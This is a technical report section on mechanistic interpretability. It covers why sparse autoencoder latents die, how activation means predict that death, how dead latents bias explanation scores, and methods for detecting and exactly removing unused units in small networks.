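"Towards Monosemanticity" concludes that the cluster of rarely firing latents was an artifact of training the autoencoder, not a property of the transformer. Neel Nanda's replication on a different one-layer model, published as a comment with the paper, complicates this. He found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same incoming weights, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it reflected something real about the model.

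But when he trained an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around another one. The activations may determine the cluster's direction, but the autoencoder seems to form a cluster regardless, which favours the artifact explanation. Either way, treating these latents as separate features would mean counting nearly the same detector many times.

### An auxiliary loss for dead latents

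Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, which they defined as not firing in 10 million tokens. They also cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

They made two changes. First, they started each latent with incoming weights that pointed along its output direction. Second, they added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. If e = x − x̂ is the remaining error and ê is the dead latents' attempt to rebuild it, the total loss is

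‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is a small constant. Only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations take part in ê. Since they compete only with one another, a latent that always loses to the live ones can still receive a gradient.

With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. That is still about 1.1 million dead latents. The 7% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auxiliary loss.

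### Why a large mean kills latents

These remedies work better on some networks than on others. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identically configured autoencoders on a range of models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures. In the worst cases, most latents were dead before training began, because some activations had a mean much larger than their variation from input to input.

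For example, suppose x has two entries, which vary slightly around a mean of (10, 0). The autoencoder has four latents and no biases yet, and only the latent with the largest pre-activation fires (k = 1). The table gives the pre-activations, with each latent's incoming weights in the heading.

| Input | A (0.8, 0.6) | B (0.6, −0.8) | C (−0.6, 0.8) | D (−0.8, −0.6) | Winner after subtracting the mean |
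|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) | 8.8 | 6.6 | −6.6 | −8.8 | A |
| (9, 0) | 7.2 | 5.4 | −5.4 | −7.2 | D |
| (10, 1) | 8.6 | 5.2 | −5.2 | −8.6 | C |
| (10, −1) | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.8 | −7.4 | B |

The mean adds 8 to A's pre-activation and 6 to B's on every input, and subtracts 6 from C's and 8 from D's. Variation between inputs changes each pre-activation by at most 0.8, too little to change the order. A therefore wins on every input, so its winning doesn't indicate which input is present. B is always positive but never wins, while C and D are always negative. Subtracting the mean from the inputs leaves only this variation, and each latent then wins once.

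### Predicting death from the mean

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where μ is the vector of mean activations and σ is the vector of their standard deviations. In the example above, γ is 10.

For a latent with random incoming weights of length 1, the constant shift from the mean is approximately normal across latents, with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of activations. The part that varies with the input has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Over N inputs, its largest value is about C standard deviations, and C is 4.26 for N = 100,000. A latent is always negative if its shift is too far below zero for even that largest value to rescue it. The probability of this is

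Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as before. The number of activations cancels out. To fire under TopK, a latent must clear a higher bar, and the probability that it never does is about

Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

for n latents. This second probability includes the latents that are always negative. It is accurate only when γ is above about 3, because it assumes that nearly the same latents have the largest pre-activations on every input.

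With k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formulas predict that at γ = 5, 20% of latents are always negative and 94% never fire. At γ = 15, the figures are 39% and 98%. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and in both about 98% of latents were dead at initialization.

The researchers then compared γ with initial death rates in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k and 0.82 for latents that were always negative. The combinations come from only 19 models, so they are not independent tests. But death rates also rose steadily with γ in synthetic data where the researchers set γ directly, which is better evidence that a large mean causes the deaths.

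The result depends on how one measures γ. The researchers first rescaled each token's activation vector to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within one large vision model was −0.61. The rescaling is justified because lengthening an input vector multiplies every pre-activation by the same amount, which doesn't change which latents have the largest pre-activations.

The formula for always-negative latents also overestimates the share of dead latents in some layers by 5 to 15 percentage points. It treats the varying part as normally distributed, but real activations sometimes take extreme values that make a latent fire even though the formula counts it as dead.

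### Why training doesn't fix it quickly

A dead ReLU unit can recover if its inputs change, and in an autoencoder the shared bias b changes every latent's input. In the example, B could be selected instead of A on (10, −1) if training lowered A's pre-activation there by more than 0.6. But C's own weights get no gradient, so its pre-activation can't rise above zero on any input until the first entry of b reaches about 8.7.

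Simon and colleagues saw the same difference in speed on synthetic data. At γ = 20, latents that had lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, while the always-negative ones recovered slowly as b approached the mean. With b frozen, the always-negative latents never recovered. At γ ≥ 30, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

The bias b is slow to learn the mean because the live latents learn to reproduce it first. They learn faster because a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large. Little error then remains to push b towards the mean. The delay therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and the ESM3 layer with the same γ started with the same share of dead latents, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times larger. After equal training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83%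 for the ESM3 layer.

Recovery also kills some latents. As the latents that reproduce the mean become less active, others can fire, but some that were barely positive fall below zero. In a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents that lost the competition fell by 79 percentage points, while the share that were always negative rose by 76. The auxiliary loss prevents much of this secondary death when γ is moderate. It can't help latents that are negative from the start, because in the version tested they contribute nothing to ê.

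### Subtracting the mean

The remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. This reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In one middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training with the ordinary method, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring.

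Bricken and colleagues had already started b at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. Simon and colleagues explain when this matters and why the choice of centre is important. A few tokens with huge activations can pull the mean away from the other activations. In a layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the dead share from 58% to 92%, while centring on the geometric median lowered it to zero.

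Centring the data doesn't prevent all dead latents. On the genomic model Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization. Four directions held 99% of the variation in the model's 4,096 activations, so only latents aligned with those directions could activate. Rescaling the data to have equal variation in every direction prevented these deaths. Strong sparsity penalties and high learning rates can still kill latents later in training.

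### Dictionary size is not a feature count

If only 12 million of a dictionary's 34 million latents are live, the dictionary can't describe 34 million features. It may not describe 12 million either, because several live latents may cover what a smaller dictionary represents as one feature. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096.

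A dead latent isn't evidence that the network lacks a feature, because a latent has no assigned feature until it learns one. When no latent represents a particular concept, the autoencoder may have failed to learn it even if the network represents it. Simon and colleagues tested this in ESM3 by counting how many of 187 biological concepts at least one latent could identify well.

| Latents in dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
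|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Both autoencoders in each row received the same activations, so at least 39 concepts were present in the activations but missing from the uncentred dictionary with 2,048 latents. Quadrupling that dictionary's size recovered only 12 more concepts, fewer than centring did at the original size. A list of ESM3's dead feature groups based on the uncentred dictionary would have included many features that the network represents.

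### Explanation scores that leave out the dead

Researchers often judge a dictionary by asking a language model to explain each latent and then testing whether the explanation predicts when the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues report excluding the 168 dead latents and the 292 rare ones from their analysis, together 11% of the dictionary.

Other exclusions are less visible. Delphi, a widely available pipeline for this kind of scoring, was released with Paulo and colleagues' *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). In a discussion of the post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, one of Delphi's contributors wrote that, as far as they knew, the pipeline silently excludes all dead latents. They added that a change to log this more clearly had just been submitted, and that differences in the number of dead latents probably affect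 the score.

The example command in EleutherAI's software documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, collects activations on 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in such a run, so some live latents may be left out along with the dead ones.

Excluding dead latents can raise a dictionary's average score. If a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which 600 score 0.9 and 400 score 0.6, the average is 0.78. If the 400 are dead instead, the average over live latents is 0.9, so the dictionary looks better although it explains less. Dead latents can also lower the average, if the remaining latents each cover several features and become harder to explain. Scores are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries unless researchers also report how many latents were alive.

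### Live latents in untrained networks

Even a live latent with a good explanation may not represent anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They explained 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model then used each explanation to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens.

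In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers as its input. A random network still gives the same token a consistent starting vector, so a latent can learn to fire on that one token, which is easy to explain correctly.

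The paper's title is a little too strong. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues could separate the two with a different measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract features, while latents from random models generally stayed tied to a few tokens.

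Only some tests in the earlier one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues support Heap and colleagues' statement that explanation scores distinguished trained from random networks. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's weights, the median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled network, because more of its latents fired on a single token. The test that clearly favoured the trained network measured whether a latent's explanation predicted which next tokens the latent made more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

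Checking a latent's effect on the output matters in trained networks too, because an autoencoder's loss depends only on how well it reconstructs the activations. For example, an autoencoder trained on the hidden layer of the six-unit XOR network could have a live latent for the unread unit h5, and switching that latent off would not change any of the network's answers.

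## How to detect unused units, and what removing them settles

Finding the unused units before interpreting a network can prevent many of these mistakes. Each of the tests that run quickly misses at least one kind of unused unit, and more thorough tests need more compute.

### Firing frequency

A unit's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which its output is above zero. Running N inputs through the network once gives the frequency for every unit. A unit with a frequency of zero is dead on those N inputs. If the stated input set is small enough to run in full, like the four XOR inputs, this test shows for certain which units are dead on that set.

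Usually the inputs are only a sample, and the unit may fire on others. If it fires at rate p, it stays silent on N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, the live unit h2 fires on one XOR input in four. Four random draws would miss that input 32% of the time, and it takes 11 draws to bring this below 5%.

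For the OPT language models, 20 million tokens give an upper bound of 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens, so a "dead" unit could still fire up to 150 times in a billion tokens. The real bound is looser because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and are not independent samples.

The bound also applies to only one unit at a time. If 1,000 units all fired at a rate of exactly 3/N, about 50 of them would be silent in the sample. For m units at once, the bound is ln(20m)/N, or about 10/N for 1,000 units.

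Firing frequency can't detect unread units, constant units or copies. It also doesn't measure how much a rare firing matters.

### Mean activity and the dormant score

Smooth activation functions rarely output exactly zero, so researchers often look for units with low average activity instead. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each unit's mean absolute activity by the average for its layer:

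sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)

where H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. The paper says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but by this formula they average 1. A threshold of 0.1 therefore selects units with at most a tenth of the layer's average activity.

Sokar and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, mostly using agents that play Atari games. The share of dormant units rose as the agents trained. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 images, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and rose when the researchers kept shuffling them. The researchers conclude that changing targets are the main cause. Pruning the dormant units during training didn't affect the agents' performance.

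They also propose recycling dormant units by giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. In this report's terms, this turns a dead unit into an unread one, which can start learning again. Someone who inspects the network just after recycling will find unread units with random incoming weights.

The dormant score takes one pass over the data, like firing frequency, but it depends on scale. If we divide h2's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100, the XOR network computes the same function, but h2's score drops from 0.4 to 0.004. h2 then counts as dormant at every nonzero threshold in the paper, even though it is the only indispensable unit in the network.

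### Gradients instead of activities

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that activity is misleading in three kinds of architecture:

- In a network with several branches, the activity after the branches merge doesn't show what each unit contributed.
- With activation functions other than ReLU, a unit with activity near zero may still be contributing and learning.
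- Normalization layers rescale activities, so a unit's size after normalization says little about the unit itself.

Gradient-based scores replace the activity in the dormant score with the size of the loss gradient at the unit. In one experiment, an agent with residual connections and normalization controlled a simulated dog. Pruning the units with low gradient scores reduced its performance less than pruning the units with low activity scores. The evidence comes mainly from reinforcement learning and concerns which units to reset during training. It doesn't show which units to leave out of an explanation.

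As printed, the formula uses the gradient with respect to the unit's activity. In a one-hidden-layer network this is g·aᵢ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and aᵢ is the outgoing weight. The dead unit h4 would have the highest score in the layer, since its outgoing weight is 3. Liu and colleagues prove that a dead ReLU unit scores zero, but their proof uses the slope of the ReLU, so it applies to the gradient with respect to the unit's pre-activation value.

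A more basic problem is that the trained XOR network makes no errors, so g is zero on every input and every unit has a gradient of zero, whether it is live or not. For interpretation, the gradient of the output makes more sense than the gradient of the loss. Its average size with respect to a unit's pre-activation is E|aᵢsᵢ|, where sᵢ here means the slope of the ReLU. This is zero for h4, whose slope is zero on every input, and for h5, which has no outgoing weight. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, but it can't detect constant units or copies.

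### Variance and outgoing weights

The variance of a unit's activity, E[h²] − (E[h])², is zero for both dead and constant units, and computing it takes one pass over the data. A cutoff above zero causes the same problem as it does with the dormant score.

The norm of a unit's outgoing weights, √(Σ a²) over all the units that read from it, can be computed without data. If the norm is zero, the unit is unread on every input. A unit with a nonzero norm may still be unused, as h4 is in the XOR network despite having the largest norm. In a deeper network, the units that read the signal may themselves be dead or unread.

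### Rank and principal components

To look for redundant units, we can put the activities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Its rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns. If leaving out a column doesn't lower the rank, that unit is a linear combination of the others. Subtracting each column's mean first turns constant units into columns of zeros, so the test detects them too. The XOR network has six units but a centred rank of 3, with h1 (or h3), h2 and h5 as the independent columns. Computing the rank takes roughly N·m² operations for N inputs and m units, with N larger than m.

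Using the rank of a layer's activations to find redundant units requires many more inputs than units. With four inputs, the rank can't exceed 4, so a layer of 100 live units would appear to have at least 96 redundant ones.

In trained networks, units' activities are rarely exact combinations of one another, so Casper and colleagues' measure ignores the last 5% of the variance. In the XOR network, two components explain 96% of the variance, so the measure counts four redundant units. That is the right number, but only by coincidence. The third component, which the measure ignores, consists mostly of h2 and accounts for 97% of the variation in the network's outputs. If we rebuild the activities from the first two components alone, the outputs are 0.55, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.42, and the network no longer computes XOR.

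Principal component analysis ranks each direction by how much the activities vary along it, which can be very different from how much the output depends on it. A low-variance component needs a separate check of its effect on the output before anyone discards it.

### Ablation, singly and jointly

Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, defines a dead unit as one that a constant can replace. This is a broader definition than the one used here, and it covers dead, constant and unread units but not copies. (Evci later co-wrote the paper on dormant neurons.) His test replaces the unit's value with its mean and adds up the changes in the loss:

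penalty = Σₖ |L(with the mean, input k) − L(original, input k)|

The absolute value prevents improvements on some inputs from cancelling damage on others. Evci uses the mean instead of zero because of constant units like h6.

This test needs a separate pass over the data for every unit, and Evci gives almost 300,000 units for the image classifier AlexNet. He therefore also proposes a first-order approximation:

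saliency = |(h̄ᵢ − hᵢ) · ∂L/∂hᵢ|

One forward and one backward pass give this for all units. In a test, it was an efficient way to detect units that had been deliberately killed by raising their learning rate. But because it relies on the gradient of the loss, it is zero for every unit in a network that makes no errors. The full penalty still works there.

Ablating one unit at a time misses interactions between units. In the XOR network, replacing either h1 or h3 alone with its mean produces a mean squared change of 0.125 in the output. Replacing both produces 0.5, twice the sum of the separate effects. In the version with outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5, the separate effects are 15.1 and 10.1, but the joint effect is still 0.5. A large gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is a reason to look for copies, though live units with correlated activities can also produce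 one.

Evci found the same problem with individual weights. He removed 160 of the 200 parameters in one layer, choosing those that gave the lowest loss when removed one at a time. This worked badly because the parameters depended on one another. Choosing the parameters whose removal changed the loss least in either direction worked much better, and choosing the smallest weights worked best.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as units are added, since six units have 64 subsets but 100 have about 10³⁰. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set of units one can remove while keeping a given share of labels is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

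The test suggested earlier for copies, which removes one unit and refits the rest, takes less computation. It can also detect constant units if the output bias is refitted. If the error is zero, the unit was unused, and the test continues on the smaller network. Each round takes one regression per unit. In a network with several layers, the error should be measured across every unit that receives input from the layer.

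### Bounds over a whole region

All the tests above use particular inputs, except for the norm of the outgoing weights. To show that a unit is dead on a continuous region, we need an upper bound on its sum. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, takes the worst case for each input separately. If input j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the largest possible sum is

c + Σ wⱼuⱼ over positive weights + Σ wⱼlⱼ over negative weights

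For h4 on the square from 0 to 1, this is −0.5, so h4 is dead on the whole square. On the square from −1 to 1 it is 1.5, so h4 isn't dead there.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a first-layer unit when the region is a box, and takes about as much compute as running the network on one input. Its bounds become loose in later layers because it ignores the relations between units. One example is the second-layer unit ReLU(h2 − h1) from the discussion of circuits. On the unit square, h2 lies between 0 and 1 and h1 between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on h2 − h1. But h2 is never larger than h1, so the true maximum is 0 and the unit is dead.

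Mixed-integer programming can prove this. Serra and colleagues represent each ReLU unit with a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If g is the unit's sum before the ReLU, the constraints are

g = h − h̄, 0 ≤ h ≤ Hz, 0 ≤ h̄ ≤ H̄(1 − z)

where H and H̄ are limits on how far the sum can go above and below zero. With z = 1, h̄ must be zero and the unit outputs g. With z = 0, the unit outputs zero. A solver then searches for the largest sum that the later unit can receive. In the example, it has to consider two cases on the unit square. If h2 is off, h2 − h1 equals −(x1 + x2), which is at most 0. If h2 is on, the difference is −1.

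With u earlier units there can be up to 2^u such cases, although solvers can usually rule out many at once. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* notes that solving a separate problem for every unit doesn't scale to large networks.

These bounds can also show that a unit's sum is never negative on the region. The paper calls such a unit stably active. Its ReLU has no effect there, so the unit is a linear function of its inputs. On the unit square, h1 is stably active. If the network allowed direct connections from the inputs to the output, it could compute XOR there with only one hidden unit, as x1 + x2 − 2h2.

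### The tests on the six-unit network

The table gives each unit's result on the four XOR inputs, except in the last row, which covers the whole square from 0 to 1.

| Test | h1 and h3 (copies) | h2 (live) | h4 (dead) | h5 (unread) | h6 (constant) | Unused units detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | h4 |
| Dormant score | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | h4 |
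| Size of outgoing weight | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | h5 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | h4, h6 |
| Mean output gradient | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | h4, h5 |
| Centred rank lost without the unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | h1 or h3, h4, h6 |
| Mean squared change, mean ablation | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h4, h5, h6 |
| Mean squared error after refitting | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h1 or h3, h4, h5, h6 |
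| Range of the sum | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | h4, h6 |

Removal with refitting is the only single test that detects all four kinds of unused unit. Checking variance, outgoing weights and rank together also detects all four, and takes less compute. None of these tests can detect an input feature that the network never represented. Detecting that requires measuring the loss separately for each feature.

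### An order of checks

Before interpreting a small network, it makes sense to run the cheap tests first and to remove copies before any single-unit ablation:

1. Write down the set of inputs that the explanation should cover. If the set is finite and small, run all of it. Otherwise, record the sample size N and the bound 3/N.
2. Record every unit's activity on these inputs. Mark the units that never fire as dead, and those with the same nonzero output on every input as constant.
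3. Mark units with zero outgoing weights as unread. Work backwards from the output, because deleting a unit in one layer can leave a unit in the previous layer with nothing to read it.
4. Remove these units, with the repairs described below. Then look for linear combinations among the remaining units and remove one redundant unit at a time, recomputing the rank after each removal.
5. Compare the outputs of the original and simplified networks on every input in the set.
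6. Remove each remaining unit in turn and refit. If the error is zero for any of them, remove that unit and repeat the step.
7. If the explanation should cover a continuous region, use bounds to check that the dead units are dead throughout it, and that the other repairs hold there too.

The recomputing in step 4 matters because deleting one unit can make it unsafe to delete another. Suppose the XOR network had a seventh unit, h7 = ReLU(x2), with a nonzero outgoing weight. On the four inputs, h7 equals h1 − h5, so the rank test would mark h7 as redundant. The outgoing-weight test would mark h5 as unread. Both results are correct, but deleting both units would break the network, because h7 is redundant only while h5 remains.

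### Exact simplification

The repairs for dead, constant and redundant units are all cases of one rule. Suppose that on the stated inputs unit j satisfies

hⱼ = c₀ + Σ cᵢhᵢ

where the sum runs over other units in its layer. We can delete unit j without changing the output if we also make these changes:

aᵢ ← aᵢ + aⱼcᵢ, d ← d + aⱼc₀

If unit j is dead, all these coefficients are zero. If it is constant, only c₀ is nonzero. If it is a copy of unit i, cᵢ is 1 and the other coefficients are zero. An unread unit has aⱼ = 0, so removing it requires no repair, whatever its activity. In a deeper network, the rule applies separately to each unit that reads from unit j.

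In the six-unit network, this takes four steps. Each step removes two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight.

| Step | Output | Parameters left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 − 2h2 + 3h4 + 0·h5 + 0.7h6 − 0.7 | 25 |
| Delete h4 | 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 − 2h2 + 0·h5 + 0.7h6 − 0.7 | 21 |
| Delete h5 | 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 − 2h2 + 0.7h6 − 0.7 | 17 |
| Fold h6 into the bias | 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 − 2h2 | 13 |
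| Merge h3 into h1 | h1 − 2h2 | 9 |

The first step depends on the choice of inputs, but the other three are valid for all real inputs. The two networks therefore agree wherever x1 + x2 is at least −0.5, and the explanation should include this condition.

Removing a unit that carries no information can still do damage if nothing replaces its constant output. Evci set most of the weights in a small digit classifier to zero during training, then removed units whose incoming or outgoing weights were all zero. A unit with no incoming weights still outputs a constant that depends on its bias. Evci hadn't implemented the step that passes this constant to the next layer, and he attributes a slight loss of test accuracy to that omission.

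In trained networks, dead ReLU units are the type of unused unit most likely to be removed exactly. Copies and unread units usually match their definitions only approximately.

### Approximate pruning

Approximate pruning removes units or weights as long as accuracy or loss stays within some tolerance. It can shrink a network much further than exact simplification. Evci reports that removing whole units reduced the size of a small MNIST classifier fivefold.

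For interpretation, the tolerance matters more than the size. Casper and colleagues point out that two networks can be equally accurate without computing similar functions. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can disagree on up to 10% of inputs if they make mistakes on different inputs. An explanation of the pruned network may then be wrong about the original on the inputs where the original does something unusual.

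Measuring agreement with the original's outputs is a stricter test than measuring accuracy, but it still involves a cutoff. For example, deleting h3 without repair preserves every XOR label at a cutoff of 0.4 but leaves the output at (0, 1) at only 0.5, so a much smaller disturbance than before could change the label.

### Training with few nonzero weights

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

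They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the loss below a target with all other nodes fixed at their mean activity over the training data. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. At the same task loss, the models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall performance.

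The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. The other 32 don't count as unused under this article's definitions, since other tasks may depend on them.

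Gao and colleagues validated their circuits with two kinds of ablation. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. The model determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Long lists caused errors in the complete model and in similarly capable dense models. This is stronger evidence than the ablations because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

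Some of their manual simplifications resemble exact ones but are only approximate. In the string circuit, one attention signal seemed to be constant. Fixing it at a constant value across the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the corresponding output to zero. In the nesting circuit, a signal from one layer closely followed a signal from the layer before. Replacing it with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero. They then removed the later signal and rescaled the earlier one. They warn that such merging can hide features that share the same nodes, so they checked the increase in loss first.

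The researchers also report that, in early experiments, the circuits did much worse on a stricter test, in which the omitted nodes take values from other inputs instead of their means. Pruning with mean ablation can therefore leave out nodes whose variation matters. The pruning method also kept some nodes that had almost no effect, which the researchers had to remove by hand.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with comparable abilities, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the largest models. They have had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes to a feature in the sparse model carry over to the dense model.

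Sparse training doesn't get rid of unused units. It produced many dead neurons, which made training less efficient. To reduce their number, the researchers kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron. They acknowledge that this may artificially keep irrelevant neurons alive. Such neurons would be harder to recognize as surplus than dead ones.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. But the same weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining it for one task may not be enough.

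### Rare inputs and backup units

The main objection to removing unused units is that the simplified network is equivalent to the original only under the conditions someone checked. A unit that was silent on the test set may respond to rare inputs, as h4 does to (−1, −1), or become active when an experimenter ablates another unit.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented this second possibility in language models. After the researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Wang and colleagues had described the same thing in 2022 as backup behaviour. A component's direct contribution to the output can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

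*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B and measured how much the rest of the network compensated, using a million tokens of the model's training data. It compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly. The heads in both studies may well have been active before ablation, so the results don't show that strictly dead units act as backups in small ReLU networks.

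It is easy to construct a network in which one does. Take the two-unit XOR network and add a unit in a second layer:

b = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2h2 − 2b

The sum inside b is never positive, so b is dead on the whole plane. Setting h2 to zero makes b rise from 0 to 1 at (1, 1). This lowers the output by 2, exactly as h2 did, so the output there stays the same. The other three outputs don't change either. An experimenter who ablates h2 would conclude that it has no role, although in ordinary use h2 alone corrects the output at (1, 1).

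In this example, bounds over the whole input plane would correctly certify that b is dead, but they don't cover experiments that change h2.

Whether b belongs in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for, as in the dispute over patching. Deleting b loses nothing about the network's ordinary answers and makes the ablation of h2 more informative, but b is needed to explain how the network behaves after damage or editing.

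*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly answers the objection. It uses methods from neural network verification to find circuits with provable guarantees, which can cover continuous ranges of both inputs and patched values. Checking a range of patched values that included zero for h2 would detect the difference that b makes. The paper's experiments confirm that these guarantees are much stronger than those from testing on samples. The likely obstacle is the amount of computation that verification needs, since even proving that single units are dead becomes impractical in large networks.

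An easier precaution for any new input is to run the original network alongside the simplified one and check that the removed dead units are still inactive, the constant units still constant and the merged units still equal. If they are, the two networks must give the same output on that input. On (−1, −1), h4 would fire, which shows that the two-unit explanation doesn't apply there.
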